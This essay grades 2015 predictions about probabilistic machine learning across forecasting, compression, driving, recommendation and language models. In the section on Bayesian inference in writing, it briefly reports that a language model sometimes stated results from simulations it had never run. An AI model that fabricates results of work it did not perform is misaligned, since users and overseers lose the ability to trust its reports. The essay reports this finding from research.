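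Bayesian optimization has done well where each trial takes a lot of time or money and a few dozen trials are enough. *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) found that the method needed fewer experiments on average than human chemists and gave more consistent results. DeepMind also used it to adjust AlphaGo's settings before the program's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. According to *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018), this raised the program's win rate in self-play games from 50% to 66.5%.

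The largest language models are too expensive to train dozens of times, though, so developers train small models and extrapolate. OpenAI (2023) reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final training loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, showed how to scale a network so that the best learning rate stays close to the same at small and large sizes. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion.

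Ghahramani's description of the best methods has held up well for laboratory experiments and moderately sized networks. For the largest networks, the published methods extrapolate from small models without maintaining a posterior over the function being optimised. A developer could still tune those small models with Bayesian optimisation, and leading companies publish little about how they tune.

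### Data compression

File compression shows why uncertainty can matter. A program that learns from a file while compressing it needs about −log₂ p bits to store a symbol to which it gave probability p. Suppose the file records three coin tosses, all heads. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian predictor gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, 2/3 on the second and 3/4 on the third. The product is 1/4, so the file takes 2 bits. A maximum likelihood predictor would be certain of heads after the first toss. Further heads would then take no bits, but the predictor could not encode a tail, because −log₂ 0 is infinite.

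The Sequence Memoizer, one of the two Bayesian compressors that Ghahramani named in 2015, applies this reasoning to text. To predict the next letter, it checks which letters followed the same preceding letters earlier in the file. Long matches are informative but rare, so the program blends their predictions with those from shorter matches and gives a long match more weight when it has occurred often. The other compressor, PPM-DP, improves an older method that also blends predictions from matches of different lengths.

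Language models now predict text far better. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used several of them to compress data. At each step, a program called an arithmetic coder uses the model's probabilities for the next piece of text to encode that piece in nearly as few bits as those probabilities allow. The decompressor runs the same model, so it can reverse each step. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the widely used program gzip.

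Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, but it also compressed images and speech better than specialised image and audio compressors. It reduced image patches to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, and speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC.

These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and the recipient needs the whole model to unpack even one gigabyte of text. Its training data probably also included much of Wikipedia. The result shows how well the model predicts, but Chinchilla isn't a practical replacement for gzip.

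NNCP, a compressor by the programmer Fabrice Bellard, avoids both problems. It trains a network from scratch on the file during compression, and the decompressor repeats the training, so the compressed file doesn't need to include the weights. In 2023 NNCP led the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which counts the size of the decompressor, by shrinking a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 11% of its original size. Its network has a single setting of the weights at any moment. Its close rival cmix blends the predictions of many models, which looks more like Bayesian averaging, but it sets the blend by gradient steps rather than Bayes' rule.

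Compression did improve because of better learned probabilities, as the weak reading of the prediction said, but the strong reading, that the gains would come from averaging over a posterior, was wrong. Chinchilla compresses well without a posterior because it was trained on so much text beforehand. NNCP is stronger evidence against the strong reading because it also works without averaging but starts with no data, which is when averaging should help most.

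### Automatic data analysis

The Automatic Statistician built models by adding or multiplying simple patterns, for instance to describe a cycle that grows over time. At each step it tried many such changes, kept the most promising model and tried to extend it. In a series from Mauna Loa, the Hawaiian site known for its carbon dioxide records, it found five components, including a smooth upward trend that alone explained 98.6% of the variation.

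The program used the evidence, p(D), to determine when to stop adding components. For example, one model of a coin might assume that the coin is fair, while a more flexible model treats every bias as equally plausible. For three heads in a row, the fair model gives a probability of 1/8 and the flexible one gives 1/4, so the data favour the flexible model by two to one. For the sequence heads, tails, heads, tails, the fair model gives 1/16 and the flexible one only 1/30, because the flexible model spreads its probability over many biases that the data do not support. Judging each model by its best fit could never favour the fair coin, because the flexible model can always fit the data at least as well.

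Ghahramani hoped that work like this would lead to AI systems for data science. Such systems now exist, but the popular ones are based on language models. In 2023 OpenAI added a tool to ChatGPT that lets the user upload a data file and ask a question about it. The model writes a program to analyse the data, runs it, reads the output or error message, and revises the program before explaining the result. The tool can do far more kinds of tasks than the Automatic Statistician, including cleaning data and drawing charts.

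The Automatic Statistician compared its models on a common scale and wrote its report directly from the model it chose. It also tested that model and reported failures, such as significant discrepancies between the data and the first component in a series on sulphuric acid. A language model can run the same tests, but its design doesn't require it to, and its explanation may not match what the program it wrote did.

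Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) combined the two approaches in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*. A language model proposes a statistical model as a probabilistic program, Bayesian inference software fits it, and the language model then criticises the fit and proposes a better model. This replaces the fixed list of patterns with any model the language model can propose. But data science systems do not generally work this way, so the prediction came true in a changed form.

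### Personalisation

A hierarchical model has separate parameters for each person and uses everyone's data to estimate how those parameters vary. Suppose users of a film service like an average of 20% of the films they see and, given how much users vary, this average counts as much as ten observations. A new user who likes three films out of three gets an estimate of (2 + 3)/(10 + 3), or 38%. Someone who has liked 240 out of 300 gets (2 + 240)/(10 + 300), or 78%. Other people's data affect the estimate heavily when there is little data about someone, and much less when there is a lot.

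Large recommenders get a similar effect without a separate model for each user. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system in which one network uses a person's viewing history to pick a few hundred videos and a second network ranks them. All users share the same weights, so training on one person's history improves predictions for people with similar histories. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender at Meta with 1.5 trillion parameters that treats a user's actions as a sequence, much as a language model treats words.

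Systems that serve billions of people don't use the separate model of each person that Ghahramani thought necessary, so the strong reading of the prediction failed for recommendation. Uncertainty still matters in deciding what to show, because a service gets no feedback on a film that it never recommends. Some methods for this maintain a posterior distribution and favour options that might be good, while others try options at random. Companies rarely disclose which they use.

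Some medical applications support Ghahramani's prediction better. The antibiotic vancomycin can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high, and patients clear it from the blood at very different rates. Software can start from a prior based on earlier patients, update it with one or two blood tests, and calculate a dose for the individual. Rybak, Le and colleagues (2020) prefer this Bayesian approach in their US guidelines, *Therapeutic monitoring of vancomycin for serious methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus infections*. Ghahramani expected a posterior to be worth computing when data are scarce and errors are dangerous, as they are in vancomycin dosing.

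### Weather forecasting

In his Oxford lecture, Ghahramani used the weather to explain where uncertainty comes from. Measurements are noisy, a model leaves out some influences, and its parameters may be wrong. Meteorologists had already been using ensemble forecasts since the 1990s, running a physics simulation many times with slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in 15 of 50 runs, the forecast chance of rain is 30%.

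The first neural networks to rival these simulations gave only one forecast each. They learned by minimising squared error, which made their forecasts too smooth, as Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a half-strength storm in both places, although the real storm will pass through only one of them, at full strength.

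Newer networks produce many different forecasts, and their developers train them with the continuous ranked probability score. Training needs only two forecasts at a time. If these are x₁ and x₂ and the true value is y, one version of the score is

½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|)

and lower is better. Suppose the true temperature is 20°C. Forecasts of 17 and 18 score 2, because both are too cold. Forecasts of 18 and 23 score 0, because the truth lies between them. The network can't exploit this by always placing one forecast on each side, since it draws the two independently, and if it spreads them too widely both will often land far out on the same side. Its expected score is best when it draws from the true distribution.

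If one of the two forecasts is exactly right, the score is 0 however wrong the other is. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) adjusted the formula to avoid this kind of problem. ECMWF put the resulting system, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025.

In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier compared ECMWF's neural networks with its physics-based system. The networks' errors were typically 5% to 15% lower for forecasts several days ahead. Their rain forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra notice. The networks also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but tended to underestimate the storms' strength.

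AIFS ENS is a single network with 229 million parameters. Its 51 forecasts differ because random noise enters the calculation and most start from slightly different conditions. It has no distribution over its weights, so it does not meet the strong reading. Its calibration is also imperfect. Lang and Magnusson report that its forecasts spread too widely for a range of upper-air variables, probably because it uses starting conditions designed for the less accurate physics-based system.

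Google DeepMind's FGN model comes closer to what Ghahramani described. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) writes down the Bayesian prediction integral and approximates it with a deep ensemble of four networks. The differences between the networks represent epistemic uncertainty, and 32 random numbers, which each network draws afresh at every step of a forecast, represent aleatoric uncertainty. The same numbers affect the calculation across the whole globe, which keeps the weather in neighbouring places consistent.

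In tests on 2023 weather, FGN beat GenCast, DeepMind's previous best model, on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and its score was 6.5% better on average. It was also well calibrated, in the sense that the spread of its forecasts closely matched the size of their errors.

Alet and colleagues also tested simpler versions, which give a rough idea of how much the Bayesian part contributed. A single network the size of GenCast, with basic training, was on average 2.7% better than GenCast, and training it to forecast several steps in a row raised this to 4%. The full system's larger networks, shorter time steps and averaging over four networks together account for the remaining 2.5 percentage points. The averaging may help, but most of the improvement came without it.

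The approximation was also informal. One of the original networks produced unstable forecasts, so the team discarded it and trained a replacement from a different random start. Exact Bayesian inference would have used the data to determine that network's weight.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its own AI ensemble in December 2025. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), it extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours compared with NOAA's physics-based ensemble. NOAA also combines 31 forecasts from each ensemble, and its *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the combination consistently outperforms both. This supports the general argument for averaging over different models, although NOAA gives the two ensembles fixed, equal weights instead of weighting them by posterior probability.

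Millions of people now see forecasts from such systems. Google's *WeatherNext 2* (2025) announced a product built on FGN and reported that the company's weather models now supply forecasts in Search, Gemini and Pixel phones. The product can generate hundreds of possible outcomes from one starting point, each in under a minute on a single chip. Google openly released its cyclone model in August 2026, and the model can give an extra day of warning, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

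The US National Hurricane Center has used DeepMind's model in its official forecasts since 2025. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. One storm proves little, but *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the model had, on average, predicted that year's storm tracks more accurately than the Center's official forecasts.

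These systems confirm that good forecasting needs probabilities, though meteorologists had acted on that belief for decades before Ghahramani's lecture. On the strong reading, the prediction held in a changed form, because the benefits came mainly from training a network to produce a realistic range of outcomes. ECMWF gets these benefits without representing any uncertainty about the network's weights. Representing that uncertainty may become more important as forecasters look further ahead or as the climate moves away from the training data. ECMWF has begun to publish experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*).

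### Self-driving cars

An example shows why McAllister and colleagues wanted each component to pass its uncertainty to the next. Suppose the perception component gives a 90% chance that another car is approaching and a 30% chance that, if so, it will turn across the road. The chance of a blocked path is then 27%, which is high enough to justify braking, but a planner that received only the most likely outcome would not brake.

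They suggested that, to handle many objects at once, the prediction component could map the probability that each patch of road will soon be occupied. Each tracked object would contribute to the map according to the probability that it exists, and its contribution would be blurred to reflect uncertainty about its position. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with sensors that see 100 metres ahead, would have about 3.3 seconds to do all this.

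One way to pass uncertainty along the chain is to sample several possible scenes and run the later components on each, but the computation grows fast. If perception, prediction and planning each consider ten possibilities for every one they receive, planning ends up with a thousand. McAllister and colleagues wrote that finding an efficient way to represent perception's epistemic uncertainty was an open problem.

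Kendall's slides for the paper by McAllister and colleagues also showed a chain with separate components for tracking, prediction and control. He wrote "This doesn't scale" and turned to end-to-end learning, in which one network learns to turn camera images into driving commands. He still wanted such a network to be Bayesian. But the layers of a single network already exchange long lists of numbers, which can carry information about doubtful objects without anyone designing a probability distribution for them. End-to-end learning therefore weakens the case for passing explicit probabilities between components.

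In the same year, Kendall co-founded the self-driving company Wayve with Amar Shah, a co-author of the paper. Wayve's main selling point has been end-to-end learning, but it has also published work on uncertainty. In *Probabilistic Future Prediction for Video Scene Understanding*, Hu, Cotter and colleagues (2020) trained a network that can generate several different futures from the same video, such as a car turning or going straight on. This represents uncertainty about what other people will do, but not the uncertainty about the network's own weights that Kendall seemed to call for in his slogan.

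Waymo, Google's sister company, carries paying passengers in cars without a human driver. Its researchers have published probabilistic methods for predicting how other road users will move. *MultiPath*, by Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019), describes a network that gives a probability to each of several typical paths a car or pedestrian might follow, and adds a margin of error around each path. The network needs only one set of weights to do this.

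Waymo's record makes it possible to ask whether safe driving needs Bayesian deep learning. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries over 56.7 million miles than human drivers. The study comes from Waymo, and the cars drive only in areas the company has chosen, but if "safe" means fewer injury crashes than human drivers, safe autonomous vehicles exist.

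However, outsiders can't tell whether these cars use Bayesian deep learning. Neither company publishes its full driving software, and a research paper doesn't show what runs in the cars. Waymo might average over several networks, or use the disagreement between them to detect unfamiliar scenes, without saying so. It might also use epistemic uncertainty only during development, to choose which recordings people should label. The strong readings of Kendall's claim and of the proposal to use Bayesian methods in every component therefore can't be graded. Ghahramani's view that such systems need trustworthy confidence levels can't be graded either, because the companies don't publish how well calibrated their cars' confidence levels are.

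An extra sensor may sometimes do more for a car's safety than a better estimate of the camera system's uncertainty, which is one reason a posterior might matter less than the Cambridge researchers expected. Waymo's cars carry cameras, but also lidar and radar, which measure distance directly. The white trailer in the 2016 crash was hard to see in a camera image, but such a surface reflects a laser beam well. Kendall noted in his slides that better sensing can remove aleatoric uncertainty.

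## Whether today's leading models count as probabilistic machine learning

Most of the expected benefits came from large networks with a single setting of their weights. A defender of the 2015 predictions can reply that these networks are probabilistic models, so the predictions came true under another name. Polson, Sokolov and Soyer (2026) give the fullest version of this defence in *Everything Is Prediction*, arguing that language models, learning from prompts and image generators all implement Bayesian inference.

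They are right about how these models learn and about what an ideal version would compute. Real language models only approximate that ideal, and they have no probability distribution over their weights.

### What a language model represents

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it:

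p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · … · p(x_T|x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Training searches for the weights θ that minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

over a huge collection of text. This is the negative log-likelihood, so language models learn by maximum likelihood, just as ordinary image classifiers do.

To produce text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and its fixed weights, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. All the randomness is in the choice of token. The output does not show what a different network would have predicted, even one that fitted the training text equally well.

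Token probabilities are also an unreliable guide to uncertainty about the world. A model asked for the capital of Australia might divide its probability between "Canberra", "The" and "It", although all three lead to the same answer. Conversely, a model writing a program may give nearly all the probability to one symbol at each step, even when it is uncertain whether the program will work. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent*, a position paper by 30 researchers, many of them specialists in Bayesian methods.

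Developers then adjust the model with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely. A common version maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If π₀(x) is the original probability of answer x, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best new probabilities are proportional to

π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Suppose the original model gives each of two answers a 50% probability, the first earns a reward of 1 and the second 0, and β is 0.5. The first answer's probability rises to 88%. Polson and colleagues note the resemblance to Bayesian updating, with π₀ as the prior. But this formula multiplies the prior by a measure of how much the raters liked the answer, whereas Bayes' rule uses how well a hypothesis explains the data. After this step, it is harder to justify treating the model's probabilities as beliefs.

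### Image generators

Variational autoencoders and diffusion models support the defence better, because they came out of probabilistic modelling. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network takes an image and outputs a distribution over short codes that could have produced it, and a decoder network turns a code back into an image. That distribution is an approximate posterior, and the training method is variational inference.

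A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Developers add random noise to training images, and the network learns to guess the originals with the smallest squared error. The best possible guess is the average of all the possible originals, weighted by their posterior probability. For example, suppose a pixel is equally likely to be −1 or +1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the noisy value is 0.5. By Bayes' rule the original was +1 with probability 0.73, so the best guess is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. An exact result called Tweedie's formula gives the same number:

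E[x|y] = y + σ² · d/dy log m(y)

Here x is the original value, y is the noisy value, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and m(y) is the density of noisy values. The formula needs only this density, so no one has to specify a prior over images. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step.

These models contain distributions over images or codes, but each network has one setting of its weights. Ghahramani did not include them in his five areas, and none of his 100 references is about variational autoencoders, which had appeared in 2013. These models are good evidence for his broad forecast of advances "based on the probabilistic framework", but not for his more detailed forecasts.

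### Learning from the prompt

Polson and colleagues also argue that the weights don't matter. In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti studied predictors that give a sequence of observations the same probability whatever order they come in. He proved that if such a predictor can handle sequences of any length, it makes exactly the same forecasts as someone who has a prior over some unknown quantity and updates it by Bayes' rule. On this view, a predictor is Bayesian if its forecasts respond correctly to evidence, whatever happens inside it.

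A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which serve as evidence, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

A simple case shows why maximum likelihood training might produce Bayesian behaviour. Suppose the training text consists of sequences of coin tosses, each made with a single coin. Half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If a sequence starts with heads, the coin is of the first kind with probability 0.9, so the next toss is heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In the training text, 82% of the sequences that start with heads continue with heads, so a network can reach the lowest possible loss only by predicting 0.82. Such a network gives the Bayesian answer with a single setting of its weights, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

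Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, give a short general proof. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the predictor with the lowest loss is

q(y|x, c) = ∫ p(y|x, z) p(z|c) dz

where c stands for the examples in the prompt, x is the new question, y is its answer and z is the hidden task. This has the same form as the Bayesian prediction integral, but the posterior p(z|c) covers tasks, not weights. They write that they "do not claim a Bayesian posterior over network weights".

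They also tested how close a real network comes to this ideal by training a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on secret codes that pair 20 symbols with 20 others. The network saw one pair at a time and had to predict the next symbol's partner. After 16 pairs, four partners remain, so each should get a probability of 1/4. The network could not memorise the codes, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them and training used 100,000. The entropy of the transformer's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, matched the exact answer to within about a thousandth of a bit. Simpler networks of similar size had errors orders of magnitude larger.

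Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that the prior depends on the training. In one task, a small transformer had to predict the next ball drawn from an urn. It behaved like a Bayesian who believes that no other urns exist if it had trained on only a few, and like one who allows for any mixture of balls if it had trained on many. When the number of urns was in between, longer training shifted its behaviour from allowing for any mixture to assuming that only the training urns exist. A network can therefore do Bayesian inference almost perfectly with a prior that nobody chose and that handles new situations badly.

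These experiments used artificial data. The best-known theoretical result, by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, also assumes a particular kind of artificial text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes (2026)* points out that this result does not prove that a language model performs Bayesian inference on arbitrary prompts.

### Tests on large language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models on a property that every Bayesian predictor has in such tasks. Simulating more data doesn't change its forecast on average, because simulated data contain no new information. For example, after three heads in a row, the Bayesian forecast of heads on the next toss was 4/5. If the predictor simulates that toss, it gets heads with probability 4/5, which raises its forecast to 5/6, and tails with probability 1/5, which lowers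 its forecast to 4/6, so the average is still 4/5.

Researchers tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian in several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model a record of 50 coin tosses and had it continue the sequence. Most models passed the test over 25 further tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures became more common over 100 tosses. When the researchers used numbers drawn from a bell curve instead, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

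Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models are not exactly Bayesian, but argue that the errors cost little. They measured the extra bits needed to encode the next observation with the model's probabilities instead of the Bayesian ones. After 256 observations with two possible outcomes, the cost was 0.020 bits for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. (The researchers had mixed in a small uniform probability to prevent extreme predictions.)

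After 256 observations, however, Bayesian and maximum likelihood predictions are almost the same, so these figures barely distinguish between them. On shorter records, where the two differ more, the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones. But in a task with pairs of related numbers, the loss from approximating the Bayesian answer was 0.39 bits after 25 examples and 0.13 after 100. The approximation was worse when data were scarce, which is when Bayesian averaging should be most useful.

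A model can also make a correct forecast while misestimating how much evidence supports it. With a uniform prior, one head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both lead to a forecast of 50%. One more head raises the first forecast to 60% but the second only to 51%. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this difference to measure how many observations a language model's estimate is worth. They gave nine models evidence from 64 tosses, either as a full list or as totals, then added new tosses and measured how far the estimate moved.

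A Bayesian would treat the old evidence as worth 64 tosses, whether it came as a list or as totals. The models treated the list as worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the totals as worth between 9 and 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion. When the models first wrote out the counts while reasoning, they treated the evidence in both formats as worth between 58 and 67 tosses. Their errors without this step are the most damaging result for the implicit Bayesian account, because a posterior records the strength of the evidence, which a single forecast leaves out.

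### Bayesian inference in writing

If writing out the counts helps this much, a model that reasons in text may be able to carry out the whole Bayesian calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. (Gal also wrote the 2016 thesis on dropout.) They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the model a prior and all the probabilities needed to update it.

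Without written reasoning, all five models tested made large errors after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments did. Three of the models could reason in writing. When they did, their answers were nearly exact, and the best of them matched the Bayesian program.

A harder version had no exact formula and required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, set up the problem correctly but sometimes reported results of simulations it had never run. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

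Filbry and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities for related events were consistent. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios produced contradictions in almost every test. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for another model, Gemma. The consistency seems to depend on the earlier answers being visible, and it may not last even within one conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play? (2026)* reports that belief updates in games with hidden information were roughly Bayesian at first but got worse as play continued.

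The protein experiment shows that a language model can apply Bayes' rule when someone supplies the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihoods. In a game of Twenty Questions about animals, the models had to supply their own hypotheses and judge how well each fitted the answers. Reasoning helped there too, but only the best model stayed mostly consistent with Bayes' rule for as many as ten questions.

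### What the 2015 review counted as probabilistic

Whether Ghahramani was right depends partly on what he meant by the probabilistic approach in 2015. He defined it as using probability distributions for "all the uncertain unobserved quantities in a model", including its parameters and structure. He acknowledged that the leading neural networks of the time did not represent this kind of uncertainty. His example of a network that predicts words came from *A neural probabilistic language model*, a 2003 paper co-written by Yoshua Bengio, who later proposed Scientist AI.

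Today's language models are much larger descendants of that network. Near the end of the review, Ghahramani also presented Bayesian neural networks as one of the "probabilistic analogues" of methods based on optimisation, which implies that he did not count ordinary networks as probabilistic. Counting today's language models as a success for the prediction therefore changes the criterion after the outcome is known.

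Still, in the same review he called a translation network probabilistic, and it worked much like today's language models, producing one word at a time from a single setting of its weights. So he had used the looser meaning himself before his defenders did. But in that sense the forecast was already close to true in 2015. Polson and colleagues extend the meaning even to random forests and boosted trees, common methods for analysing tables of data.

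Polson and colleagues grade each claimed equivalence as exact, true in a limit or approximate, and they class real language models as approximate. They agree that a single best setting of the weights is not a posterior, but argue that Bayesian prediction is the target these models approximate. That claim is compatible with the strong reading having failed.

### Grading the "central role"

Ghahramani's prediction that probabilistic modelling would keep a central role came true on the weak reading, because the leading language models learn by predicting probabilities for the next token and use those probabilities to generate text. Such a model can also be a component in a system that weighs hypotheses explicitly, since it can suggest hypotheses and estimate how likely an observation would be under each one. But the success of next-token training doesn't show that a larger model will start to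 keep an explicit list of hypotheses with the right probabilities.

On the strong reading, the claim failed. Almost eleven years after the review, Papamarkou and colleagues write that "Bayes has not yet reshaped LLM training", and that averaging over a posterior on a language model's parameters has required too much computation to be practical. In-context learning is the best argument for a more favorable verdict, because the strong reading also allows a posterior over hypotheses. "Held in a changed form" would be fair if the models weighted evidence in the prompt correctly. The coin experiments show that they do so only after writing the evidence out, and nothing in the models' design makes them keep the result for the next conversation.

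One benefit expected from probabilistic methods, learning from less data, arrived by another route. In his Oxford lecture, Ghahramani complained that deep networks often needed millions of examples. Language models can now learn some tasks from a handful, but only after training on vast amounts of other text.

The failure on the strong reading mainly concerns posteriors inside large networks. A system can also keep its hypotheses outside the network, and Papamarkou and colleagues propose doing this in a separate program that directs language models and other tools. Suppose this program gives a piece of code a 70% chance of passing its tests. A checking tool then issues a warning. The tool warns about 60% of code that would fail the tests and 10% of code that would pass. Bayes' rule lowers the chance of passing to 28%, and the program can use this figure to decide whether the full tests are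 worth running.

The hard part is getting the likelihoods right. Suppose a second checker with the same error rates also issues a warning. If the program treats that warning as independent, the chance falls to 6%, but if the second checker merely repeats the first, the chance should stay at 28%. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest making cautious updates and checking them against measured outcomes, but they offer their designs only as starting points. Filbry and colleagues also recommend an explicit record of beliefs, partly so that people can inspect it. For code that either passes or fails its tests, the hypotheses are obvious and the error rates can be measured. A system like Scientist AI would need hypotheses and likelihoods for statements about the world in general, where neither is available in advance.

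## Experiments on the technical assumptions behind the predictions

The researchers who predicted that Bayesian methods would become central to AI relied on several assumptions, most of them unstated. They expected that approximations requiring little compute would give good posteriors, and that better posteriors would give better predictions. They also assumed that ordinary networks would stay badly calibrated, that data would remain scarce, and that engineers would keep using dropout.

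All of these assumptions were at least partly wrong. Some methods did not do what their advocates expected. Others worked, but the forecasts failed anyway because engineers found something simpler or the problem became less important. Most of the experiments date from 2015 to 2022 and used networks that are tiny by today's standards, so they help explain the history but are weak evidence about current systems.

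### Cheap approximations

Leaving dropout on at test time was about the easiest approximation to adopt, since any network trained with dropout could already use it. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrated it with an image of the digit 1, rotated in steps. Partway through the rotation, the network classified the digit as a 5. But its score for 5 varied so much over 100 runs that the classification was unreliable, and a system that detected this variation could have passed the image to a person to label.

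They also compared dropout with two other approximations on ten datasets, including one of Boston house prices, that had between 308 and 515,345 rows. The networks were very small, usually with a single layer of 50 units. Dropout had the best log-likelihood on every dataset, and its typical error was the lowest or tied for lowest on all but one.

These tables became the usual test for new methods, but the comparisons were often unfair. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal found in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2018) that some teams trained their own methods until they stopped improving, but took the results for older methods from much shorter runs. With 4,000 passes through the data, dropout's typical error on a table about the energy efficiency of buildings fell from 1.66 to 1.08. Tuning its settings as well reduced the error to 0.54, which matched one of the newer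 methods. Overall, dropout did as well as or better than most of the newer methods, and only one stayed slightly ahead. Gal was defending his own method, but the result suggests that some of the field's apparent progress came from unequal training.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested deep ensembles on the same tables and reported better log-likelihoods than dropout on most of them. On the energy table, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 1.99 for dropout and 1.38 for an ensemble of five networks. But dropout later reached 1.21 with longer training and tuning. The ensemble had also trained only briefly, so these figures don't show which method is better. The results on ImageNet, a much larger data set, are more convincing. A single network misclassified 22.2% of the images, compared with 19.1% for an ensemble of five and 18.7% for an ensemble of ten.

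Uncertainty estimates matter most when new inputs differ from the training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested several methods' estimates under these conditions by damaging test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. It measured each method's expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size. If a network is 90% confident about a group of images but right about only 70% of them, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

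All the methods became less accurate and less well calibrated as the data were more heavily damaged. Ensembles of ten networks performed best under severe damage, though ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. Variational inference did best on damaged handwritten digits, but the researchers struggled to get it working on ImageNet or on networks that read text. On 37 million records of online adverts, it did so badly that they left it out of their charts. This fell short of Ghahramani's expectation that the new inference methods would handle millions of data points.

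*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) was the most realistic test of the period. The researchers trained networks on 35,126 photographs of the retina to detect sight-threatening eye disease, and tested them on another 53,576. The software referred the images with the least certain predictions to a doctor, and the researchers measured its accuracy on the rest.

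| Method | Accuracy with no referrals | Accuracy after referring half | Accuracy after referring half, images from India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2% | 86.1% | 77.5% |
| Variational inference | 84.3% | 88.1% | 81.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6% | 89.9% | 84.3% |
| Dropout left on | 84.5% | 91.3% | 84.1% |
| Ensemble with dropout left on | 85.3% | 92.4% | 87.1% |

Leaving dropout on in the same trained network and averaging 100 runs per image raised accuracy after referral from 86.1% to 91.3%, with no extra training. This also helped on the images from India, which came from different equipment and a different population. Gal, who also took part in this study, had promised useful uncertainty estimates from existing networks, and his method provided them here.

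Filos and colleagues criticised the field for relying on the small tables, which had 4 to 16 inputs per row. A 2016 ranking based on such tables had put dropout second from last, well below variational inference, but dropout did better on the retina images. Filos and colleagues suspected that the tables had led researchers to work on elaborate versions of variational inference and neglect simpler methods that worked on large problems.

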